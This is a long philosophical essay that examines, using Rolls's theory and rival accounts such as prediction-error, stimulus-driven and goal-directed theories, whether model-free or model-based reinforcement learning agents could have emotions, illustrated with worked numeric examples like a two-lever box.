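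The distinction applies to brains as well. In Wang and colleagues' theory, the dopamine error signal that Rolls thinks trains habits also trains the prefrontal cortex, producing a second system there that learns quickly and uses the structure of the task. If they are right, a model-free teaching signal can train the parts of the brain that support flexible choice, so its presence doesn't show that the resulting behaviour is a habit.

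## Which other accounts of emotion would credit a model-free learner with emotion?

A model-free agent in the box with two levers computes a prediction error whenever it learns from a press. Some researchers identify emotion with such learning signals rather than with how an agent chooses its actions, so on their view even this simple agent could have something like joy. Some psychological theories locate emotion in fixed responses to events, and others in several systems that control behaviour. All these accounts differ from Rolls's about at least some agents.

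### Joy as a prediction error

Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014), in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two formulas for the emotions of an agent that has just moved from state s to state s′:

joy or distress = [r + V(s′) − V(s)] × (1 − P)

hope or fear = V(s′)

Here r is the reward the agent received on the way to s′, and P is the probability that its action would lead there. The bracket is the prediction error without discounting. A positive result is joy and a negative one distress, and the factor 1 − P makes either more intense when the outcome was unlikely. Hope is a positive stored value of the state the agent has reached, and fear is a negative one. Joost Broekens, Elmer Jacobs and Catholijn Jonker kept this pairing in a longer paper, *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* (2015).

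The factor 1 − P is a problem for a purely model-free agent, which stores no probabilities. If P were the true probability, a lever that always brings sucrose would cause no joy even on the first press, because 1 − P would be 0. The agent must therefore estimate P from experience, and that estimate is a small part of a model. Broekens and Baarslag (2014) avoid the problem in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* by using only the prediction error, which Q-learning already computes.

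Suppose an agent in the box has a stored value of 0 for L and a learning rate of 0.1. The first sucrose, worth 1, gives an error of 1, which is strong joy. After 20 presses the stored value is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, so the next sucrose brings joy of only 0.12. If the sucrose fails to arrive instead, the agent's distress is −0.88, whereas at the start it would have been 0. Broekens and Baarslag give the fading of joy as a reason not to identify joy with reward, since the reward for the sucrose would be 1 every time.

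They also say that their model captures Rolls's proposal that habits involve less emotion than the learning that produced them. But a Q-learning agent fails a devaluation test however long it trains, so it doesn't shift from goal-directed action to habit as its joy fades. Its joy fades because the sucrose becomes predictable, and a planner with an accurate model would stop being surprised too. This fits the avoidance experiments, where fear declined even in rats that had no response to turn into a habit.

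An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying how predictable the reward is independently of whether the person acts by habit or for a goal. If a person presses a button by habit and the reward stays uncertain, the prediction-error account implies continuing joy and distress, while Rolls expects little emotion. If the person acts for a goal and always gets what they expect, Rolls expects emotion, while the prediction-error account implies almost none. The experiment would be hard to arrange because unpredictable rewards also seem to keep rats goal-directed, as Bouton found.

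In 2020 William Villano and colleagues asked university students to predict their exam grades and then recorded how they felt when the grades arrived. The students' emotions depended more on the gap between the grade and the prediction than on the grade itself. This is some evidence against measuring an emotion purely by what the outcome is worth, as Rolls does in his fruit-juice example. It doesn't show that the emotion is the prediction error, because an appraisal of the grade, or of oneself, could depend on the same gap.

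Jacobs and colleagues tested their formulas on a simulated agent that collected rewards in a maze. Joy and distress appeared before hope and fear. Joy weakened when the agent got the same reward repeatedly, and fear faded in a way that resembles extinction in animals. Joy and distress grew stronger when the results of actions were more random. They could not confirm the prediction that lower expectations would reduce hope and make joy or distress more intense.

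Jacobs and colleagues argue that the more a signal behaves like an emotion, the better the reason for giving it the emotion's name. Their comparison with child development is weak evidence of this kind. Infants show distress and pleasure in their first months and usually show fear at seven or eight months, but an agent's stored values can only arise from earlier errors, an order that Broekens and Baarslag acknowledge is true by definition.

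### Does hope need a model?

An agent also can't have hope and fear at once if both are calculated from the state's value. If a state leads to a reward of 1 or a punishment of −1 with equal probability, its value is 0, and the formula gives neither hope nor fear. Broekens and Baarslag therefore split the value into one part from good possibilities and another from bad ones.

In 2016 Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, went further. They argued that people hope for or fear specific events, so an agent needs a model to simulate those events. They drew on the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein's belief-desire theory, in which the intensity of an emotion is how likely a person thinks an event is, multiplied by how desirable it is. An event that has just happened is certain, so it brings joy or distress. A possible event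 brings hope or fear:

hope = the largest positive value of [probability of reaching a future state × predicted error on reaching it]

The predicted error is the discounted reward along the way, plus the discounted value of the future state, minus the value of the present state. Fear is the most negative result of the same calculation. In the box, without discounting, the older and newer definitions of hope give very different numbers.

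| Situation | Joy when sucrose arrives | Hope as stored value | Hope as anticipated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First press ever | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, sucrose on every press | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After long training, sucrose on 70% of presses | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |

A well-trained agent that is certain it will get sucrose has maximum hope by the older definition and none by the newer one. The newer definition seems closer to ordinary usage, since we don't usually hope for what we are certain to get. But it fits less well with the idea that emotion declines with practice, because under it hope lasts as long as the outcome stays uncertain.

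Moerland and colleagues tried this in a simulated taxi, where 30% of attempts to drop off the passenger failed. The agent first completed the task after about 400 steps and showed no hope, because delivery seemed certain. It showed hope on approaching the destination only after a drop-off failed, around step 500. In another task, the agent had to walk past a cliff, where it could slip in any direction with a probability of 0.01. Its fear signal rose as it approached the edge, in a pattern that depended on how it chose actions. If it sometimes picked an action at random, the signal climbed steeply right beside the cliff, because the agent might step off. If it rarely chose very bad actions, the signal was higher further away, because the agent might still wander onto the slippery path.

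On this account, a model-free learner can have joy and distress, but hope and fear require a model. That conclusion follows partly from how the account defines hope and fear. A model-free agent that learned one value from its gains and another from its losses could have hope and fear together in the sense Broekens and Baarslag use. But it could not identify the event it hoped for or feared, and Moerland and colleagues think a robot that expresses fear should be able to do so.

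Having a model also doesn't make these emotions part of goal-directed control. The agent in Moerland and colleagues' experiments chose its moves from stored action values, which it updated using its model. It used forward planning only to calculate hope and fear, which did not affect its behaviour. Rolls's intervening state, by contrast, keeps an animal working towards a goal, and he would classify the state before the outcome as motivation. Broekens has nonetheless kept the anticipatory view. In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018), he describes hope as the anticipation of a positive prediction error and holds that all emotions are manifestations of prediction error.

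### An emotion or a useful signal?

Broekens, in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, is more cautious about the label. Joy and the prediction error both decline with repetition and depend on expectations, but he asks whether that makes them the same thing. He uses control, a person's sense of how much they can influence events, to show how arbitrary a label can be. A programmer could define it as the difference in value between the agent's present and next situations, or between the best and worst next situations, and the two definitions are equally plausible. He proposes shared test scenarios in which psychologists would specify in advance how an emotion should change, and researchers would accept the results even when the label they preferred failed.

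He adds that a signal that doesn't affect behaviour can still be useful, because it helps people understand a robot. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) reviews 52 papers and names three uses for models of emotion: making learning more efficient, communicating an agent's state to people, and testing theories of emotion. None of these uses requires the agent to have an emotion. The survey also describes Rolls's theory as the view that emotions arise from events related to the goals that primary reinforcers specify, and leaves out his contrast between goal-directed action and habit. A model-free agent would satisfy this version of the theory more easily.

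The most recent work in this line makes the modest claim explicitly. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, wanted to help people who teach robots and mistake a robot's failures for an inability to learn. Their signal, Insight, is the average size of the last five prediction errors, ignoring whether each was positive or negative:

Insight = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + |δ₃| + |δ₄| + |δ₅|) ÷ 5

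If a robot breaks a vase and gets an error of −1, and its other four recent errors are 0, Insight is 0.2. Hilpert and colleagues calculated Insight for a Q-learning agent that cleaned an 8 by 8 grid, earning 0.5 for each patch of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and losing 1 for breaking a vase. Insight was highest early in training and continued in declining waves after about 2,500 steps, when the agent's rewards had levelled off but values were still spreading back from the exit. Hitting a vase produced the largest signal, which Hilpert and colleagues call "trauma-like". The agent soon avoided the vases, so it had few chances to learn to expect the penalty. The large error reflects that unfinished learning more than a lasting memory of harm.

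Hilpert and colleagues say that Insight distinguishes active learning from habitual execution, but by "habitual" they mean a settled routine, not a response that no longer depends on its outcome. They do not claim that the prediction error is equivalent to affect or human insight, and they have not yet tested whether teachers understand the signal.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, likewise define their subject as building emotional states into an AI's representations and decisions, without implying that the AI feels them as people do. Some of their examples are looser than this definition, such as a humanoid robot that moves less when its battery runs down, which they describe as "anxiety-like" behaviour. By Rolls's standard, it would matter whether the robot could learn a new, arbitrary action to recharge itself.

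Wang (2025), in *Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning*, gives value a larger role. In this theoretical model, built-in responses to things such as sweet tastes assign positive or negative value to whatever concepts are active at the time. These learned values produce craving before an outcome, and the built-in response produces enjoyment when the outcome arrives. A separate module uses the values to make plans, so the emotional part doesn't depend on planning. However, each learned value stays linked to the built-in response that created it, so eating enough suppresses cravings for food but not other cravings. An agent that stores a single number for L has no such link and would meet Wang's description only partly.

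These accounts therefore support different claims about the agent in the box, which has a signal that behaves like joy in some respects. To favour them over Rolls's theory of emotion, researchers would need to show that people's emotions follow the size of prediction errors equally well whether people act by habit or for a goal.

### Emotion as a fixed response

Some psychologists think a typical emotional response looks more like Rolls's habit than like his goal-directed action. Agnes Moors, a psychologist at KU Leuven, calls their theories stimulus-driven and describes several of them in a 2017 reply to critics, *The Integrated Theory of Emotional Behavior Follows a Radically Goal-directed Approach*. In affect program theory, evolution built in links between certain problems and the responses that worked best for our ancestors, so danger triggers a tendency to flee and an insult triggers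 a tendency to attack. Each link is the core of a basic emotion such as fear or anger, and changes in the body support the response. Appraisal theories link responses to a person's evaluation of an event, such as whether it harms their goals and how much control they have over it.

These theories allow for deliberate action but usually treat it as a way of regulating emotion. A person who feels the urge to hit a rude colleague may stop themselves because they would lose their job. Moors describes stimulus-driven theorists as calling the urge emotional and the restraint non-emotional, which is nearly the reverse of Rolls's claim.

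Moors notes that stimulus–response links can come from practice as well as from evolution, but affect program theory reserves basic emotions for particular inherited links. On this view, neither planning nor just any learned response would give an agent emotions. A Q-learning agent that has learned to press L has no such inherited link. A robot whose designers had given it a fixed response to danger would come closer to qualifying, whether or not it could also plan.

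In 1872, Charles Darwin reported putting his face against the thick glass in front of a puff adder at the zoo, determined not to move if it struck. He jumped back when it did, though he knew that jumping would achieve nothing, so the response did not depend on its outcome. Rolls could classify the jump as a reflex and treat any fear as a separate state that the jump did not require. To favour a stimulus-driven theory over Rolls's, researchers would have to show that such inflexible responses account for most of what people do when they are emotional, including their slower and more varied behaviour.

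Moors doubts that each emotion has its own pattern of appraisals and action tendencies. She asks for evidence that these are more alike within one emotion than between different emotions, especially when people have little reason or opportunity to control themselves. Theorists often respond to inconsistent results by dividing a feature such as control into subtypes, adding further conditions, or describing the response more abstractly. If danger leads to fleeing, fighting or freezing, for example, they may say that it always leads to seeking safety. Moors objects that this explains very little, because the theory still has to explain why a person fled instead of fighting.

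### Moors and the goal-directed alternative

In Moors's own theory, an emotional episode begins when a person notices a discrepancy between the situation and something they want. If a colleague insults someone who wants respect at work, that person can shout, joke, walk away, stop caring about respect, or reinterpret the insult as a cry for attention. They tend to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which depends on how much they value each possible outcome and how likely they think it is. This assessment can be fast and unconscious. Stimulus-driven processes run at the same time, but she thinks they determine behaviour only in special cases.

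Alarming events can therefore lead to opposite actions. It may be best to flee from a tiger, but someone who hears their train entering the station and may miss it should run towards the sound. Moors attributes the difference to what fleeing and approaching would achieve. A fixed link between threat and flight can't explain it without further conditions.

Moors does not think that "emotion" picks out a scientific category, so this view doesn't clearly support Rolls, though both give goals the leading role. For Moors, emotional behaviour is behaviour in episodes that people regard as highly relevant to their goals, and the processes behind it also produce ordinary behaviour. Running, for example, needs the same activity in the legs whether a person is frightened or jogging. Beliefs about emotion can still affect behaviour. Someone who thinks of their shouting as anger may shout more readily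 because their culture partly excuses angry people, but Moors attributes this effect to the belief rather than to an emotion.

So a planner could produce most of the behaviour that people call emotional, and a model-free agent could produce the rest, which is stimulus-driven, but neither would need a special emotional state. If experiments showed that people's responses to a threat change with the value of each action, that would support Moors over stimulus-driven theories, but it would not decide between her and Rolls. To do that, researchers would need to know whether a state representing the goal's value explains anything, such as how long a person persists, that the values and probabilities of the outcomes don't.

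### A response that is neither habit nor plan

Sennwald, Pool and Sander (2017) replied in *Considering the Influence of the Pavlovian System on Behavior* that Moors had left out a third source of control, Pavlovian learning. Pavlovian responses begin with a stimulus, as habits do, but they can change as soon as the outcome loses its value.

Sennwald and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Eva Pool and colleagues with people who loved chocolate. An image that had accompanied the smell of chocolate drew the participants' attention, so they judged a line more quickly when it followed the image. After they had eaten their fill of chocolate, the image no longer had this effect. Sennwald and colleagues explain the change by affective relevance, which is how much a stimulus matters to a person's present needs and values. They consider relevance central to how emotions arise, so they would like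 a theory of emotion to include the Pavlovian system alongside the goal-directed one.

Moors answered that Pavlovian learning is a way of acquiring knowledge, not a separate way of causing behaviour. A person may learn that an image predicts chocolate, but another process has to turn this prediction into a response. That process could be a fixed reaction to chocolate or a judgement about what to do. She similarly argued that addicts who seek a drug they no longer enjoy may be using it to serve another goal, or that taking it may have become a goal in itself.

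Moors partly disagrees with Sennwald and colleagues about what counts as a mechanism, but their exchange identifies a kind of agent that Rolls's contrast leaves out. Such an agent learns that a light predicts sucrose, and attends to the light only when it needs sucrose, but has never learned what either lever does. It has no goal-directed actions, and Rolls holds that a Pavlovian response needs no intervening state. For Sennwald and colleagues, the agent would still have an important ingredient of emotion. A Q-learning agent that stores only numbers for the levers would lack that ingredient, because it has no representation of the outcome whose relevance could change. A planner could have it if its own needs determined what each outcome was worth.

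Their account would gain support over Rolls's if devaluing an outcome immediately changed people's emotional reactions to its cue but not their actions to get it. The chocolate experiment doesn't show this, because it measured attention, which is only an indirect sign of emotion.

### Defensive behaviour without fear

In 2018 the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and Nathaniel Daw, who had earlier proposed that habit corresponds to model-free learning, sorted mammals' responses to danger into six kinds. Three are reactions (reflexes, fixed reactions such as freezing, and habits). The other three are goal-directed actions, which may be based on a simple learned link between an action and its outcome, an implicit forecast of what actions will lead to, or a forecast made by explicit deliberation.

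This resembles Rolls's five levels, but LeDoux does not assign fear to one of them. He has argued elsewhere that the circuits that detect and respond to threats operate without consciousness, and that fear is the conscious experience of being in danger, which depends on further cognitive processes. On this view, freezing, avoiding a shock by habit, or planning an escape does not prove that an animal is afraid.

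By that standard, a model-free agent that has learned to avoid a punishment has a counterpart of one defensive reaction, and a planner has counterparts of the more flexible actions, but neither has fear on these grounds alone. Rolls also separates emotional states from conscious feelings, so part of the disagreement is about which of the two to call "emotion". LeDoux's usage would be more helpful if reported fear and defensive behaviour often occurred without each other even when the behaviour was goal-directed, as with the volunteers who calmly pressed a button to cancel a shock. LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine similarly argued in 2016 that drugs which reduce defensive behaviour in animals often do less for people's feelings of fear because the two depend on different systems.

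### Emotion as a short cut

In 2017, Dominik Bach and Peter Dayan approached emotion through decision theory. An animal's best response to a predator depends on where the predator might go, how fast it is, what escape routes exist and what else the animal needs. Finding the best response exactly would take far more computation than any brain could manage. Bach and Dayan proposed that brains instead use a range of pre-programmed algorithms that approximate it well, and that these algorithms produce the behaviour typical of emotions.

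On Bach and Dayan's proposal, emotion doesn't depend on a single kind of control. Learned values or a limited search with a model could help approximate the best choice. But a plain Q-learning agent lacks the feature they emphasize, because its learning rule is general and contains no ready-made solution to a problem such as escaping a predator. An animal needs such a solution because it may not survive enough encounters to learn one.

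Their proposal also oddly implies that a perfect planner would be a worse candidate for emotion than a limited one, because an agent that could compute the best action exactly would not need such short cuts. Rolls's theory suggests otherwise, because a perfect planner would still represent what its goals are worth.

Experiments with a simulated predator could help decide between the two accounts. If people under immediate threat used the same approximate strategy even when a better one was easy to calculate, and reported strong fear while doing so, that would favour Bach and Dayan. If their fear depended mainly on the value of what they were trying to reach or escape, and weakened when a fixed strategy took over, that would favour Rolls.

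## On Rolls's view, do model-free agents lack emotion while model-based agents could have it?

A simple model-free agent lacks emotion on Rolls's view, because it doesn't represent a goal or what the goal is worth. A model-based agent could be in the state that Rolls identifies with emotion, but having a model isn't enough. Rolls draws neither conclusion himself. Both come from combining his claims about animals with claims about programs, and that step is the weakest part of the argument.

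### The argument in steps

For model-free agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. Emotion is the intervening state that represents the reward value of a goal while that goal controls behaviour.
2. A habit goes from stimulus to response without this state.
3. An agent under model-free control acts only by habit.
4. Therefore a model-free agent lacks emotion.

In the 2025 review, Rolls calls emotions "intervening states elicited by an instrumental reinforcer" that provides the goal for an action. The claim that habits lack emotion is mostly his, but he writes that a habit has "no need" for an intervening emotional state, which is weaker than saying that the state is absent.

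The claim that model-free control is habit is an inference, though Rolls comes close to making it when he describes the dopamine error signal that trains habits, and when he writes that the brain can produce stimulus–response habits "using reinforcement learning". In *Rapid Rule-Based Reward Reversal and the Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Rolls, Vatansever and colleagues, 2020), people earned points by responding to some images and not to others. When an expected reward failed to arrive, they could follow a rule to switch their choices after that single trial. Rolls and colleagues write that this kind of switch "goes beyond model-free reinforcement learning". But Rolls doesn't treat such fast reversal as a condition for emotion.

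At most, these remarks support the view that habits come from model-free learning. The argument requires the converse, that model-free learning produces only habits. The Sokoban agent, which learned to plan through model-free training, is a counterexample. The claim is safer if we limit it to agents that choose by looking up stored values or responses.

The argument also assumes that Rolls's terms apply to programs. If only animals can have rewards, as his definition suggests, no artificial agent has emotions, with or without a model. The question about model-free and model-based agents is interesting only if we drop this restriction.

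A model-based agent represents what its actions lead to and what those outcomes are worth now. That is the main thing the intervening state has to represent, so such an agent could be in that state. This doesn't follow from the claim about habit, because something can lack habits without having emotions, as a stone does.

### How strong is the conclusion?

The conclusion depends on which of the three claims about habit we attribute to Rolls.

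If habits by definition involve no emotion, an agent that acts only by habit has no emotion, even if a researcher finds a signal in it that rises and falls as joy does in people.

If habits merely involve less emotion than the same animal's earlier, goal-directed behaviour, the argument that model-free agents lack emotion fails. A Q-learning agent chooses by the same method throughout training, so it has no earlier emotional phase to compare with. We could say that such an agent probably has little emotion, but observations of people and animals becoming calmer with practice wouldn't support this.

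If habits don't need emotion, the agent's choices give us no reason to think it has any. An animal's brain might still produce an emotional state, but in a small program we can check. The model-free agent in the box with two levers stores only a number for L, a number for R, a learning rate and a rule for exploring, none of which represents sucrose. So the weakest claim about habit, together with this full list of the program's contents, gives us good reason to say that the agent lacks Rolls's intervening state.

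We can't make such a list for a neural network with millions of weights. Until someone finds out how the network chooses its actions, the claim that habits don't need emotion doesn't settle whether the agent could have emotion.

### What a punisher has to do

A remark Rolls makes about habit learning applies easily to programs. He writes that a punisher only has to make the responses it follows less probable, with "no implication that the punisher feels like anything in particular".

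Suppose an agent in the box stores no values, only a preference for each lever. Both preferences start at 0, so it presses each lever half the time. It presses L and receives a reward of −1. Under a common learning rule with a learning rate of 0.5, its preference for L falls to −0.25 and its preference for R rises to 0.25. The probability of pressing L is now:

P(L) = e^(−0.25) ÷ (e^(−0.25) + e^(0.25)) ≈ 0.38

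Nothing else in the agent has changed. The −1 has done everything Rolls says a punisher must do in habit learning, so the fact that engineers call a negative reward a punishment doesn't justify inferring that the agent fears L.

Rolls's remark is about feelings, and he allows for emotions that aren't conscious, so it doesn't show that the agent has no emotional state. We still need his condition that a goal controls the behaviour to show that. The −1 is a reinforcer, and the lower preference for L is a state it produced. If emotions were just states that instrumental reinforcers produce, almost every program that learns from reward would have them. Excluding habits matters more for programs than for animals, because most animals that learn habits can also act for goals.

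### Six kinds of agent

| Agent | Emotion on Rolls's view? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning agent that stores its values in a table | No | It stores a number for each action and nothing about the outcome, so no goal can control its choice. |
| Policy network with frozen weights | No, if it has learned only fixed responses | It links what it observes to an action without predicting an outcome. |
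| Agent still training with a value estimator | Probably not | It registers whether things went better or worse than expected, but not which goal it gained or missed. |
| Agent with the successor representation | Borderline | It predicts the outcome and uses its current worth, but adapts poorly when the route to the outcome changes. |
| Game-playing planner | Not on this evidence alone | Its goal controls its choices, but it has few of the other features that Rolls describes. |
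| Network that learned to plan through model-free training | Possibly | Its plans help to control its actions, but researchers haven't shown that the plans depend on what the goal is worth. |

Many systems train a policy, which chooses the actions, together with a value estimator, which predicts how much reward to expect. Training uses the estimator's prediction errors to adjust both parts. Suppose the estimator predicts a reward of 0.9 in the box and the policy presses R, which earns 0.5. The error is −0.4, so R becomes less likely. After training, developers can discard the estimator, because the policy can choose actions without it.

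Before that happens, the agent has a prediction error after a reward is delivered or omitted, which a frozen copy lacks. This error doesn't seem to qualify as an emotion on Rolls's view, even though he now places emotion after the outcome. Its only effect is to make a response more or less likely in future, which is the role Rolls gives the dopamine signal in habit learning. It doesn't make the agent look for another way to get the sucrose. Rival accounts that identify joy with prediction error would imply a different conclusion.

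A network can keep learning with its weights frozen, as Wang and colleagues' network did, so frozen weights don't always mean fixed responses. Whether such a network belongs with the fixed policies or with the planners depends on what it computes.

The successor-representation agent is borderline because Rolls's intervening state both represents what a goal is worth and lets the animal find any action that will reach it. This agent represents the goal's worth well but is unreliable at finding such actions. Rolls gives no rule for an agent that does only one of these properly.

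### Isn't a stored value an intervening state?

A Q-learning agent looks up a number that represents expected reward after it sees L and before it presses it. This number affects the choice, so a critic could say that it is an intervening state. Rolls gives this objection some support by describing the pleasure that the sight of food produces as an "expected value" signal.

One reply is that a Q-learning agent stores each value for a particular action. If L jams, the value of 1 stored for L doesn't help the agent find another way to the sucrose. But a frightened animal whose usual jump is blocked tries something else.

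The critic can strengthen the objection by considering model-free agents that store a value for each state, such as being in chamber A. Suppose the experimenter adds a chain that also leads to A. When the agent first pulls it, it reaches a state worth 1 after an action it expected to be worth 0. It can learn to pull the chain from that error alone, before it gets any sucrose. A state's value can therefore train any action that leads to the state, much as fear of a tone can train any response that ends the tone. This is close to Rolls's two stages of emotional learning.

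A better reply is that an ordinary model-free agent stores a value without storing which kind of reward it is for. In Rolls's account, hunger has to increase the reward value of food but not of water. He says that different rewards must be on a common scale so that an animal can choose between them, but that they are not "converted into a common currency". The model-free agent's stored value is a common currency. Chamber A would be worth 1 whether it contained food or water, so an agent that had just eaten couldn't lower the chamber's value only if it contained food.

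This reply works against most model-free agents but not against every possible one. A designer could have an agent learn separate numbers for food and water from its prediction errors, and multiply each by the agent's current need:

value of a lever = hunger × expected food + thirst × expected water

Suppose lever L earns 1 unit of food and lever R earns 1 unit of water. If hunger is 1 and thirst is 0.5, L is worth 1 and R 0.5. After a meal, hunger falls to 0.2, so L is worth 0.2 and the agent presses R straight away. It passes the version of the devaluation test in which the animal eats its fill, without having learned which chamber either lever leads to. If the food from L became nauseating while hunger stayed the same, the agent would keep pressing L, because it doesn't distinguish one food from another.

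Such an agent represents the value of a general kind of goal. It predicts what kind of reward will follow, so whether it is still model-free is partly a question of terminology. The objection shows that the distinction between model-free and model-based agents doesn't exactly match the distinction between agents that lack something like Rolls's state and agents that have it. But it doesn't show that the agent with one number per lever has such a state.

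### Can an agent have habits if it never had goals?

A critic could say that Rolls's claim about habits doesn't apply to a Q-learning agent, because the agent doesn't have habits at all. An overtrained rat first pressed the lever to get food, whereas a Q-learning agent never acted to get food because it never represented the food.

Rolls's explanation of outcome devaluation supports this objection, because it describes a habit as what goal-directed behaviour becomes after long practice. Later in the same review, though, he describes an organism that learns by trial and error, with reward strengthening the link between a stimulus and the response that came before the reward. He calls this "stimulus–response or habit learning", and it needs no goal-directed phase. By that description, a Q-learning agent is a reasonable example of habit learning, although, as Miller and colleagues point out,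 it compares values when it chooses.

A Q-learning agent is also a weaker candidate for emotion than an overtrained rat because it was never goal-directed. Bouton's overtrained rats became sensitive to devaluation again after a surprise, so they still had the knowledge needed for goal-directed action. If Rolls is right, the emotional state could return along with goal-directed control. A surprise cannot make a Q-learning agent pursue sucrose as a goal, because the agent has no knowledge of sucrose.

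The objection does change the reason for the verdict. We shouldn't say that the agent's emotion has faded through practice, or use the evidence about fading emotion in people to support a claim about the agent. The agent lacks Rolls's state for the same reason that *Euglena* does when it swims towards light, which is that no represented goal controls the movement.

### Behaviour or the whole agent?

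People have many habits as well as emotions. Rolls's definition depends on whether the goal controls the behaviour at the time, so it applies to episodes of behaviour rather than whole animals. Kool and colleagues describe habit and planning as systems that compete and cooperate within the same person. On this account, it would make little sense to call somebody "a habitual agent".

Someone can also be in an emotional state unrelated to what they are doing. A man who has just heard that his father is ill may drive home by habit while very upset, and we could learn nothing about his distress from a failed devaluation test on his driving. Rolls says that recalling a reinforcing event can produce an emotion just as experiencing one can, and that moods can occur without any external stimulus, as in some types of depression.

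On Rolls's view, an agent lacks emotion if a goal could never control its behaviour in any episode. The Q-learning agent in the box meets this condition whichever lever we test and however we change the rewards, unless we also change its design. Goals can sometimes control the behaviour of a person, a rat or a program that has both a habit controller and a planner, so the better question for them is when they act for goals.

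A single choice can also depend on both systems, as it does in Bao and colleagues' simulated person. Rolls's claim that emotion is weaker during habits suggests that emotion could come in degrees, but he doesn't say how weak a goal's influence can be before emotion disappears.

### Why planning isn't enough

A chess engine predicts the positions its moves could lead to and chooses the move with the best prospects. If a programmer changed the rules so that being checkmated won the game, and updated the engine's scoring to match, it would immediately start playing to get checkmated. Its behaviour depends on the value of the outcome, but few people would say it hopes to win.

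Rolls doesn't identify planning with emotion, which partly answers the question. He assigns plans with many "if … then" steps to a reasoning system, which can give up an immediate reward for a better one later. He thinks this system competes with the emotional system, which tends to pursue the largest immediate reward. A chess engine that sacrifices its queen to force a checkmate ten moves later resembles the reasoning system more than the emotional one.

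This also means that an agent doesn't need long plans to have emotions. A rat that wants sucrose and knows that L brings it already has what goal-directed control requires. Researchers who ask whether an agent is model-based often want to know how well it searches many steps ahead. For Rolls, it matters more that a goal with a current value controls even a single step.

The rest of the answer lies in what else Rolls says about emotion.

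| Feature in Rolls's account | Chess engine |
|---|---|
| The animal can learn an arbitrary action to reach its goal | It can win in many ways, but only by choosing among legal moves. |
| There are many kinds of reward and punisher, each with its own emotional state | It has one goal. |
| Bodily needs change what each reward is worth | Winning is always worth the same. |
| Rewards compete, so that each is sometimes the goal | Nothing competes with winning. |
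| Missing an expected reward produces a state that can make the animal try harder | An engine that has stopped learning plays the next game as if it had not lost the last one. |

Rolls also says that part of the definition of emotion must refer to its functions, and he lists nine in *What are Emotional States and Their Functions?* Emotional states prepare the body for action, make behaviour flexible and motivate it. They help animals communicate and form social bonds. They also affect how an animal judges events, help it store and recall memories, and can keep it working towards a goal for minutes or longer. A chess engine behaves flexibly but has few of the other functions.

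Rolls doesn't say how many of these functions a state has to serve. A solitary animal's fear of a predator is still fear, even if it has nothing to do with social bonds. The list is better read as a description of what emotions usually do than as conditions every emotion must meet. His theory therefore gives a strong reason to doubt that a chess engine has emotions, but it doesn't specify how elaborate a planner would have to be to qualify.

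In an afternoon, a student could write a small model-based program that comes closer to having emotion on Rolls's view. It could have several needs that change over time, outcomes whose value depends on those needs, and a model of which actions bring which outcomes. When an expected outcome failed to arrive, it could enter a state that lasted for a while and made it try other actions. Rolls would probably want the reward to come from the food itself and not from the fall in hunger, since he notes that a drop of food in the mouth is a powerful reward for an animal, whereas food put straight into its stomach is not.

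Some readers may object that if so little code is enough for emotion, Rolls's theory has left out something essential, such as a living body or feelings. Rolls could reply that his definition is operational and that an emotional state need not be conscious, so saying that the program has one means only that a certain kind of state helps to control its behaviour. Alternatively, he could insist that emotion requires genes and brains. His explanation of why emotions evolved depends on genes that specify goals, but his definition of a reward doesn't mention genes, and he accepts learned rewards. If a designer specified the goals instead, the state could still do the same job.

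### What would passing or failing devaluation show?

Passing an outcome-devaluation test shows that the current worth of an outcome affected the agent's choice. On Rolls's terms, this makes the behaviour motivated. It is evidence for emotion only in that the agent meets one of the main conditions. The chess engine passes when its scoring changes, and the agent that multiplies expected food by hunger passes after a meal, so passing doesn't show that an agent has the other features in Rolls's account.

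Failing a devaluation test is informative only if the agent knows what the action earns and that the outcome is now worthless. Work on incentive learning shows that we can't assume it does. If it does and keeps acting anyway, the outcome's current worth probably isn't controlling that action at that time, and Rolls would expect little emotion to be involved in producing the action. The agent might still act for goals in another situation.

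For a tabular Q-learning agent, the test adds almost nothing, because we can predict the result from the table. It is most useful for a large network that might have learned to represent goals during model-free training. If such a network passed, with controls for rehearsal and learned responses to cues, it would go from an unlikely candidate for emotion to a possible one. Experimenters could then test the other features that Rolls describes. They could jam the practised lever and see whether the network looks for another way to the same outcome, or satisfy one of its needs and see whether only the matching outcome loses value.

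### Agency and intent in model-free agents

Several philosophers have asked whether artificial agents have other mental or practical capacities, and their answers don't always match what Rolls's account implies about emotion.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents in a minimal sense. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's idea that an action comes from an internal state that learning has linked to a behaviour because the state indicates something about the world. When a bird learns to eat red pellets, for example, a visual state that indicates red pellets comes to cause pecking. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets the same conditions but isn't naturally described as an agent. It learns to produce the label "panda" when it is in a state that indicates a panda.

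According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour, which means producing outputs because they help to bring about good results later. AlexNet's label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, whereas a Q-learning agent's actions do affect what it meets next, and its learning takes this into account. Suppose one move earns 3 points and another earns nothing but leads to a position where the agent can earn 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second move has a value of 9, so the agent learns to prefer it. Butlin therefore counts DQN, the Atari system, as an agent with goals.

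Butlin uses "goal" differently from Dickinson and Rolls. For Butlin, a system has a goal because of how learning shaped it. For Rolls, the goal's present value has to control the action. DQN can have a goal in Butlin's sense and still fail every devaluation test. Butlin also mentions emotion, along with making plans and reflecting on one's motives, as a feature of human agency that doesn't seem essential to agency in general. So it is consistent to say that a Q-learning agent is an agent and has no emotions.

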